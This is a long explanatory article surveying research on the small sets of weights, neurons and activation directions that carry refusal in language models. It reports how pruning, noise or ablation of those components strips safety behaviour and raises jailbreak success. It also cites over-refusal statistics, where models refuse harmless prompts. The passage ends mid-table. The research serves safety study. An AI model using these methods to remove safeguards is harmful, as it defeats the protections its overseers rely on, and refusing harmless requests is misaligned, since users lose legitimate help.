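# Finding the Small Set of Parameters That Carries Safety Behaviour in Language Models

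## Refusal, parameters and circuits: the background

Chat assistants built on large language models usually refuse some requests, such as a request for help planning a fraud. Refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers measure most often. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Several research groups claim that refusal depends on very few of them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, put the share at about 3% in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Other work puts the share of weights behind harmful answers at about 0.0005%. A safety region is a set of components, of any size, that someone claims carries safety behaviour.

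Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can weaken a model's safety even when the data are harmless. Wei and colleagues suggest that a very small safety region would help to explain why so little training does so much damage. A developer who knew which weights mattered could also strengthen refusal by training only those, as *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attempts, and leave the model's other abilities mostly unchanged. The developer could instead freeze those weights while a customer fine-tunes the rest. Both plans fail if the search picked the wrong weights or missed some of the right ones.

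### What a transformer layer contains

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of an attention block to the vector, then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

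Attention uses four matrices to move information between tokens. The query and key matrices produce a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. The value matrix produces that information, and the output matrix maps it back into the residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

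The MLP works on one token at a time. The original design had two matrices; *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed versions with three, and this gated form is now common:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\,]$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that maps zero to zero. The gate and up matrices each expand $h$ into a longer list of intermediate values. The gate list scales the up list, and the down matrix brings the product back to the original length.

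Take a tiny MLP with vectors of length 2 and three intermediate values. Its gate matrix might be

$$W_{\text{gate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{gate}}h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The $-1$ is a single weight. Setting it to zero changes the second output from 3 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The pair $(2, -1)$ is a row. It computes only the second output, so zeroing the row makes that output 0. A neuron is a whole intermediate unit. The second neuron consists of the second row of the gate matrix, the second row of the up matrix and the second column of the down matrix, which together hold six of this MLP's eighteen weights.

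Papers use the word "neuron" loosely. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight, and Yu and colleagues for a row. From here on, weight, row and neuron keep their meanings from the small example, even when a paper uses the terms differently.

A percentage means different things depending on whether it counts weights or neurons. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 3% of the weights is 240 million, 1% is 80 million and 0.0005% is 40,000. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 14,336 intermediate units, or neurons, per layer. Each neuron has 12,288 weights (3 × 4,096), so 40,000 weights would make up just over three of the model's 458,752 neurons.

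A given percentage of neurons is a smaller percentage of parameters, because the attention and vocabulary matrices also contain weights. In this model, 1% of the neurons comes to about 56 million weights, or 0.7% of the total. A percentage of rows is harder to convert, because a gate or up row has 4,096 weights and a down row has 14,336. One percent of the MLP rows could contain from 43 million to 150 million weights, depending on which matrices they come from.

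### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model refuses some harmful requests, but not dependably. Developers then apply post-training. In supervised fine-tuning they collect harmful prompts with suitable refusals and minimise

$$-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})$$

which is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability. Each training step nudges the trainable weights in the direction that lowers this number. Other methods learn from comparisons between replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

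In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods. Success rates differed greatly between model families but were stable across sizes within a family, so they concluded that training data and procedure matter far more than size. The training objectives above score the reply and don't specify where in the network refusal should go, so any arrangement of weights that produces the desired reply satisfies them, including a redundant one.

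### Measuring refusal and harm

A typical experiment puts a list of harmful prompts to a model and scores the replies. Many papers take their prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 written by a language model. It is repetitive: Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench, the benchmark from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Its main measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For a behaviour $y$ and replies $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$,

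$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y)$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not.

The measured rate depends heavily on $c$. Phrase matching, which searches the reply for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", takes the least compute. Wei and colleagues compute their ASR this way, so it is strictly a non-refusal rate. The alternative is a trained classifier, often called a judge. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label prompts and replies safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, counts any evident attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code would not run.

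Phrase matching, which checks a reply for typical refusal wording, can misjudge whether a model gave harmful help. If a model apologises and then complies, phrase matching scores the reply as a refusal. It also scores gibberish, or an enthusiastic reply with nothing useful in it, as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48, and the HarmBench classifier by 0.01.

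Phrase matching is especially unreliable when an experiment deletes weights. If enough weights are deleted, the model can no longer write grammatical text or phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% even though its answers help no one. To guard against this, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report both a refusal score based on phrases and a safety score from Llama Guard 2 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A third check, on ordinary tasks, is needed to show that the rest of the model still works.

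Trained judges make mistakes too. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven of them on the same replies and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports judges performing near chance on the output of attacked models. Its sample was hard, since people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the flag for just 1,437 of 6,642. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a better result from a smaller check, in which Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies and all five of its errors were harmless replies marked as harmful. So a rise in ASR from near 0 to 90% is probably real if people have checked the judge on similar replies, but a five-point gap between two papers with different judges is very weak evidence of a real difference.

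A model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful prompts, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When the team removed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, the model fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. The weights were the same in both runs, so anyone testing the effect of a weight edit has to keep the system prompt fixed.

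### A toy network with two paths to refusal

A refusal circuit is a sparse set of components, together with the computation they perform, that researchers claim produces refusal. They test such claims mostly by ablation, which means setting chosen weights or outputs to zero and seeing what changes. A mask marks each component kept with a 1 and each one ablated with a 0.

Consider a network with four neurons. A and B each output 1 when a request is harmful and 0 otherwise. C and D handle grammar. The network refuses whenever A + B is at least 1, so A and B are parallel paths and either can trigger refusal on its own. The network behaves as follows when given a harmful request.

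| Mask (A, B, C, D) | Ablated | A + B | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | A | 1 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | B | 1 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | A and B | 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | B, C and D | 1 | yes |

Suppose a researcher proposes A as the refusal circuit. A is sufficient, because it still produces refusal when every other neuron is ablated, as the last row of the table shows. A set is necessary if the behaviour fails when that set is removed, and A does not meet this test because B still produces refusal without it. The pair A and B is both sufficient and necessary.

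The pair also passes a specificity test, which compares the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating random sets of the same size and depth. Ablating any of the other five possible pairs of neurons leaves refusal intact. In a real model, this control helps distinguish weights that carry refusal from weights whose removal disrupts refusal only because deleting that many weights damages the model.

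Completeness is the most demanding property. A complete set contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup paths, so in this example it must include both A and B. An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient set could return A on one run and B on the next, and both results would count as successes even though they don't overlap. Real models may be similar. Yu and colleagues ran separate searches on one model and found different, only partly overlapping circuits, each sufficient for refusal without the others.

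Even a set that is both sufficient and necessary in the tests may be incomplete, because the tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to include. Suppose B responds only to harmful requests in French, but all the test prompts are in English. A passes both tests, since A alone produces refusal and ablating A ends it, and the results don't reveal B.

The toy network also helps interpret a well-known result about activations, the values that a model computes afresh for each prompt. In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a single direction in activation space. Erasing that direction sharply reduced refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.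 But even a single direction would not imply a small set of weights. In the toy network, erasing the sum A + B ends refusal, yet two separate neurons feed that sum. In a real model, thousands of neurons and heads across many layers could all write to the same direction.

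## The case for a separable safety region: scoring single weights

Researchers who expect refusal to depend on few weights usually argue from how models are trained. Safety training comes after pretraining and is much shorter. On this view, it leaves the model's earlier abilities in place, including the ability to carry out harmful tasks, and adds a small function that recognises a harmful request and turns the reply into a refusal. Such a function shouldn't need many weights, and because it does a different job from the rest of the network, its weights should be distinguishable from the ones behind general ability.

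In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which they called a wrapper, and this created the illusion that the capabilities had changed. Further fine-tuning on a task where a wrapped capability was useful restored it within a few gradient steps. If safety training adds a wrapper that is this easy to remove, that would explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety.

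*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) gives a geometric version of the idea, based on experiments with artificial text generated from a formal grammar. In these experiments, the change $\Delta W$ that safety fine-tuning made to a weight matrix $W$ lay mostly in the left null space of $W$, the output directions that $W$ never uses (the vectors $v$ with $v^\top W = 0$). Such an update adds to the layer's output in these unused directions and barely disturbs what the layer already computed.

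The view that safety is only a thin layer added to the model is probably too strong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) attributes a large part of alignment to superficial knowledge, but finds that reasoning and the integration of context matter too. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts localised components as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but denies that they show safety as a whole to be an appended filter. Weight-level experiments can test the narrower claim that some weights matter a lot for refusal and very little for anything else.

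### Two scores for a single weight

To test this, Wei and colleagues needed to rank billions of weights by their importance to refusal. They borrowed two scores from research on pruning, the deletion of unimportant weights to make a network smaller. Their 2024 paper started this line of work, and *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) still uses one of the two scores and subtracts general ability in the same way.

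They built two datasets. For safety, they set aside 100 AdvBench prompts for evaluation and collected refusals from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to the other 420, which gave 7,220 pairs of prompt and reply. For general ability, called utility in this literature, they took 45,874 pairs of ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca-Cleaned, after removing anything related to safety. They computed each score on a sample of 128 pairs.

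Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, introduced the first score as a way to prune networks before training them. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the fine-tuning loss, the negative log-probability of the reply in example $x$. The SNIP score of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The gradient gives how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1, so its score on that example is 0.1.

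Wei and colleagues take the absolute value on each example before they average. A weight that helps one refusal and hinders another by the same amount gets a high score, even though its signed average would be zero. A weight whose removal would make refusals more likely also gets a high score. A high score means that the likelihood of the refusal text is sensitive to the weight, in either direction.

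The second score, Wanda, comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of the $j$-th input over all the tokens of the replies. If a weight is −0.5 and its input is 3 on one token and 4 on another, the norm is 5 and the score is 2.5. This equals the size of the change in the layer's output if the weight were set to zero. Wanda needs no gradients, but it measures only the change in that layer's output, and even a large change there might have little effect on later layers.

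Both scores rank each weight only against the others in its row, so the top 5% for safety is the top 5% of every row in every attention and MLP matrix. If refusal depended on a few entire rows, this procedure could not single out those rows, because it selects the same share of weights from every row.

### Subtracting general ability

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the model also lost its general abilities. Its average accuracy on six standard tasks, including commonsense reasoning and school science questions, fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer four.

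Wei and colleagues had expected some overlap. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that it is illegal and write a grammatical reply, and only part of that work is specific to safety. Their solution is a set difference. Let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q\%$ of weights by safety score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p\%$ by utility score. The safety region is

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

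which contains the weights in the first set that are not in the second. Take a row of six weights with these invented scores:

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 9 | 10 |
| $w_2$ | 8 | 2 |
| $w_3$ | 6 | 7 |
| $w_4$ | 5 | 1 |
| $w_5$ | 2 | 8 |
| $w_6$ | 1 | 4 |

The choice of $p$ and $q$ determines which weights survive:

| $q$ (safety) | $p$ (utility) | Top for safety | Top for utility | Survivors |
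|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | $w_1, w_2$ | $w_1, w_5$ | $w_2$ |
| 50% | 33% | $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | $w_1, w_5$ | $w_2, w_3$ |
| 50% | 50% | $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | $w_1, w_3, w_5$ | $w_2$ |
| 67% | 50% | $w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4$ | $w_1, w_3, w_5$ | $w_2, w_4$ |
| 33% | 83% | $w_1, w_2$ | all but $w_4$ | none |

Raising $q$ can only add weights to the set difference, and raising $p$ can only remove them. The weight that matters most for refusal, $w_1$, is never included, because it also matters most for everything else. So the set difference returns only the refusal weights that a model could lose without much other damage, and their number depends on the researcher's choice of $p$ and $q$. Wei and colleagues tried values of both from 0.1 to 90 and reported the best combinations, which makes their results somewhat flattering.

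In the real model, with $p$ and $q$ both at 5%, removing the top utility weights from the top safety weights left 2.41% of all weights. About half of the top safety weights were therefore also top utility weights, compared with about 5% if the two rankings were unrelated. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a sign that safety and utility are more separate in MLP layers.

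### Directions instead of weights

Safety and utility might be easy to separate in another coordinate system even if they share many weights. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on directions in each matrix's output. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, which is 4,096 for the smaller model's matrices.

Their method, ActSVD, runs the model on the safety data and collects a layer's outputs, $WX$. A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the output lies along each. Let $\Pi^s$ be the projection onto the top safety directions, meaning the operation that keeps the part of a vector along those directions and discards the rest. The utility data give a second projection, $\Pi^u$. The part to delete is

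$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

and the edited matrix is $W - \Delta W$. The formula takes the part of the output that lies along the safety directions and strips out whatever also lies along the utility directions. What remains is the part to remove.

Suppose outputs have two coordinates, the top utility direction is $(1, 0)$, and the top safety direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An output of $(3, 4)$ lies entirely along the safety direction. Its part outside the utility direction is $(0, 4)$, which the edit removes, leaving $(3, 0)$. The first coordinate, which is the utility part, is unchanged. In general, because $\Pi^u(I - \Pi^u) = 0$, the edit does not change the layer's output along the chosen utility directions for any given input. If safety training writes into directions that the rest of the network leaves unused, as the null-space result suggests, this edit should remove refusal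 with little effect on utility.

### What removal did to Llama 2

Wei and colleagues measured refusal in three ways on the 100 held-out prompts. The ordinary setting includes the system prompt and takes one reply. In the suffix setting they dropped the system prompt and appended strings that other researchers' attack method had optimised to break refusal. In the sampling setting they dropped the system prompt and the usual chat formatting, drew five replies per prompt and counted a success if any of the five was not a refusal. Before any edit, the ASR in the ordinary setting was 0. These are some of the results, with accuracy averaged over the six tasks:

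| Model | Removed | ASR, ordinary | ASR, suffix | ASR, sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | at most 6 directions per matrix | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72% of weights | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
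| Llama 2 13B | at most 120 directions per matrix | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Wei and colleagues set a limit of 3% on the weights they removed, which is the source of the well-known figure, and a limit of 2.5% on directions (fewer than 100 of 4,096). Within those limits, they could raise the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) above 0.9 by deleting weights and to about 0.7 by deleting directions.

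Wei and colleagues describe the cost to utility as mild, which understates it at the weight level. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51 when ordinary refusal collapsed, a loss of about a third of the model's margin over guessing. When accuracy stayed at 0.58, the model still refused 94 of 100 plain requests. Safety and utility separate better at the level of directions in this model, where ordinary ASR reached 0.71 with no loss of accuracy. They separate less well in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the combination that raised ordinary ASR to 0.91 cut accuracy to 0.52.

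A small number of directions doesn't imply a small number of weights, because a change along one direction can alter every entry of a matrix. The same is true of the refusal direction in activation space. The result for directions therefore supports only the claim that refusal is separable from general ability.

The ASR here comes from phrase matching, which counts gibberish as a successful attack. In the six accuracy tasks, the model only chooses between given answers, so they barely test whether the edited model can still write. The comparison also has no control using random sets of weights of the same size. In a different experiment, Wei and colleagues found that deleting 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and also weakened safety. Deleting the weights with the *lowest* safety scores left accuracy largely stable in the smaller model and slightly improved its resistance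 to attack. This supports the scores, although the Wanda version of this edit lowered resistance in the larger model.

Researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%. But at the same level of model accuracy, deleting the heads with the best classifiers raised ASR less than deleting the weights chosen by set difference. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the network, so finding it in a component is weak evidence that refusal depends on that component.

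The second check replaced the full refusals with just their opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The set difference worked about equally well with these shorter replies, which are quicker to process. But SNIP measures the sensitivity of particular refusal text, so a weight could score well by helping to produce the apology, even if it plays no role in recognising harm.

Wei and colleagues ran these experiments on two models from one 2023 family, which they chose because few strongly aligned models had public weights. They found that freezing the top safety weights did little to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusal.

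### Expected Safety Impact

A newer score changes both factors in SNIP's product. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, begin with the average safety of a model's own replies to harmful prompts:

$$\mathcal{S}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is a reply that the model generates, and $s(y)$ is the probability that a judge model assigns to the reply being safe. The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a parameter $\theta_i$ is

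$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{S}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation, which serves as an estimate of how far the parameter is likely to move.

SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight because it estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. A weight that is already close to zero therefore gets a low score even if its gradient is steep. But fine-tuning makes small changes to weights rather than setting them to zero, and a small change to a near-zero weight can matter as much as the same change to a large one. Suppose two weights have the same gradient and a standard deviation of 0.02, but one has the value 0.001 and the other 0.1. SNIP scores the second 100 times as high as the first, while ESI scores them equally.

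Qi and colleagues compute the standard deviation from a single copy of the model. Each weight has only one value in that copy, so $\sigma$ presumably measures the spread of a group of weights, such as the matrix that the weight belongs to. In that case, ESI ranks the weights within a matrix by gradient alone, and $\sigma$ only affects comparisons between matrices.

ESI also replaces SNIP's loss with $\mathcal{S}$. SNIP measures the probability of one fixed refusal per prompt, whereas ESI counts any reply that the judge classifies as safe. ESI also works on base models that have had no safety training. Gradients can't pass through the model's discrete choice of each token, so Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of tokens, dominated by the most likely ones. They translate the blend into the judge's vocabulary by matching identical tokens. The gradient can then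 flow from the judge's output back to the weights. They used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and a different judge gave very similar results.

To test the score, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured ASR on HarmBench. With noise on 1% of the weights, the rates in per cent were:

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
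| Llama 3 70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

The random column provides the control that the Llama 2 comparison lacked. Adding the same noise to randomly chosen weights has almost no effect. The scoring is also stricter than phrase matching, because GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 and only replies that fully carried out the harmful request counted. If the noise had reduced a model to gibberish, almost none of its replies would have counted, so these models must have kept a fair amount of general ability. How much is unclear, because Qi and colleagues report no accuracy figures for them.

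ESI's margin over SNIP is harder to interpret because the test favours ESI. Noise is close to the kind of change that ESI estimates, whereas SNIP estimates the effect of deletion. All the methods in the table rank weights by safety score alone, without subtracting utility. The experiment therefore shows that refusal is sensitive to a small share of weights in much newer and larger models than Llama 2, but not that those weights are specific to safety.

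Qi and colleagues then added up the scores in each layer to locate the important weights. In dense models, which use all their weights on every token, many were in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention blocks, and some were in the MLPs. Mixtral and the Qwen3 models they tested are mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs ("experts") in each layer and use only a few for any one token. In these models, the high scores shifted to the experts in late layers. Experts hold most of the weights in these models, which would raise their total scores anyway, but that doesn't explain the shift to late layers.

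This seems to conflict with the finding that safety and utility are more separate in MLPs, but the two papers measured different things. Wei and colleagues measured how much the safety and utility rankings overlap in each layer, while Qi and colleagues measured the total sensitivity of safety. A value matrix could matter a great deal for refusal and just as much for everything else. Qi and colleagues use their ranking to choose which weights to train or freeze.

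### What a one-at-a-time score misses

SNIP and ESI are first-order scores: they assume that the effect of changing a weight is its gradient times the change. For a set of weights the predicted effects simply add up. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which selects weights with a score of this type, writes out the approximation for its own method and notes that the sum leaves out all interactions between weights. With the next term included, the change in loss from deleting a set $A$ is

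$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{i \in A}\theta_i\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in A}\theta_i\theta_j\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial \theta_j}$$

The second sum contains a term for every pair of weights, and first-order scores ignore it.

Scoring weights one at a time can miss those that back each other up. Let the strength of refusal be $r = a + b - ab$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so that $r = 1$. Deleting either weight leaves $r$ at 1, but deleting both takes it to 0. The gradient is $1 - b = 0$ with respect to $a$ and $1 - a = 0$ with respect to $b$. Both weights therefore score zero, although together they carry the entire behaviour.

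The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two weights of 5 and −5 multiply the same input and add to the same output. Deleting either one changes the output a lot, so both score highly, but deleting both changes nothing. Signed scores would cancel when summed, but SNIP and ESI take absolute values, which loses that information. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) handles such cases by choosing weights for their joint effect, using an approximation that includes the pairwise terms. This makes the search very hard, because a model with 7 billion weights has more than $10^{19}$ pairs, not counting larger groups.

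Interactions may matter less when someone deletes 1% of a network than when they delete almost all of it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) links first-order scores to drastic drops in performance mainly when few weights remain. The removal experiments also don't depend on the approximation, because Wei and colleagues measured the real joint effect of deleting their set, and refusal collapsed in Llama 2. But a first-order ranking can't rule out that other weights also carry refusal and score near zero because something else backs them up. *Concrete Ticket Search* responds to the problem by learning which groups of weights to keep all at once, instead of scoring weights individually.

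## The same case at larger scale: neurons, attention heads and layers

Some researchers select whole neurons, attention heads or layers instead of scoring individual weights. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 352,256 neurons, 1,024 attention heads and 32 layers. With so few candidates, a team can ablate each head in turn or try all 528 runs of consecutive layers. The weights inside a unit also change together, so the test detects weights that compensate for each other within the unit, though it still misses compensation between units.

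Larger units should also be easier to interpret. A researcher can check which prompts activate a neuron or which tokens a head attends to, but there is no comparable way to examine a single weight. Larger units are also simpler to edit, since "freeze layers 7 to 12" is a complete instruction, whereas a mask over single weights has billions of entries. However, selecting a whole layer is less precise because it includes everything else the layer does.

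### Neurons that change during alignment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that behave differently after safety training. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) on ordinary conversations, then applied DPO with preference data about harmlessness. For each neuron $i$, they compared its activation $a_i$ before and after the DPO stage while both models read the same text, a prompt followed by the earlier model's reply. The change score is

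$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the reply tokens for 200 prompts, about 40,000 in all. If a neuron's activation differs by 0.3 on one token and 0.4 on another, its score over those two tokens is about 0.35.

A high score shows only that a neuron changed. To test whether the change matters, Chen and colleagues ran both models side by side. At each token, they copied the chosen neurons' activations from the aligned model into the unaligned one, let the unaligned model choose the next token, and repeated the process with that token added to the text. They call this dynamic activation patching.

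They report that patching the top 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) recovers over 90% of the aligned model's safety. They measured safety with a trained cost model that gives safer replies lower scores. On BeaverTails, their main test set, Llama 2's average cost fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the aligned model. On HarmBench it fell from 5.0 to −8.0, closing 81% of the gap to the aligned model's −11.0. In Gemma, the patch closed 81% of the gap on BeaverTails and 71% on HarmBench, both below the reported 90%.

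The controls are good. Patching random neurons, matched to the selected ones in number per layer, had no effect. The patched models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

But the training method limits what the experiment can show about location. Chen and colleagues aligned their models by learning a scaling factor for each MLP neuron's activation and left all the original weights unchanged, so alignment could act only through those neurons. A few per cent of them carried most of the effect, but the experiment can't show whether the same would be true of ordinary safety training, which can also change attention.

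The selected neurons weren't specific to safety either. When the team trained another copy of each model to be more helpful, around 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also among those selected for safety. Giving the safety-trained Llama 2 the helpfulness-trained activations on these shared neurons made it more helpful and less safe, and the reverse swap did the opposite. This is evidence against a separable safety region, since the two behaviours seem to need different activations of the same neurons. The neurons were also hard to interpret. The vocabulary most closely associated with the top neurons included food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety.

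Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, select units from a single model, with no unaligned partner. They use "neuron" for a row or column of a weight matrix. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set out the selection rule. For one harmful prompt $x$, a row's importance is the change in the model's internal representation that results from removing it. The $m$ most important rows in each matrix count as active. The safety region for that matrix is

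$$N = \bigcap_{x \in D} \mathrm{Top}_m(x)$$

the rows that are active on every harmful prompt in the dataset $D$.

The published code sets $m$ to 1,000 for the query, key and value matrices and 2,000 for the MLP's up and down matrices. A query matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows, so about a quarter of them count as active on any one prompt. Zhao and colleagues keep only the rows that are active on every prompt, which narrows the selection much further, to less than 1% of the model. Their method, SN-Tune, trains only those rows.

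Under this rule, a single prompt can disqualify a row. For example, the rule excludes a row that responds only to requests about weapons if the dataset also includes a request about fraud. The rule doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it could keep a row that helps with grammar on every prompt. Like Wanda, the importance score measures a change inside the model, which may not affect the reply.

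### Neurons that separate harmful from harmless prompts

Comparing the two kinds of prompt directly should remove neurons that respond to everything. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, did this in eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and in the matching base models. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and ranked neurons by the size of

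$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} a_i(x) - \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} a_i(x)$$

where $P^+$ contains harmful prompts and $P^-$ harmless ones, 100 of each in the main experiment. They kept the top 0.1% across all layers, after excluding neurons that were among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.1% is about 459 neurons, or 0.07% of the weights.

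The causal test set those neurons' activations to zero. On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the refusal rates in per cent were:

| Model | Before | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 58 |
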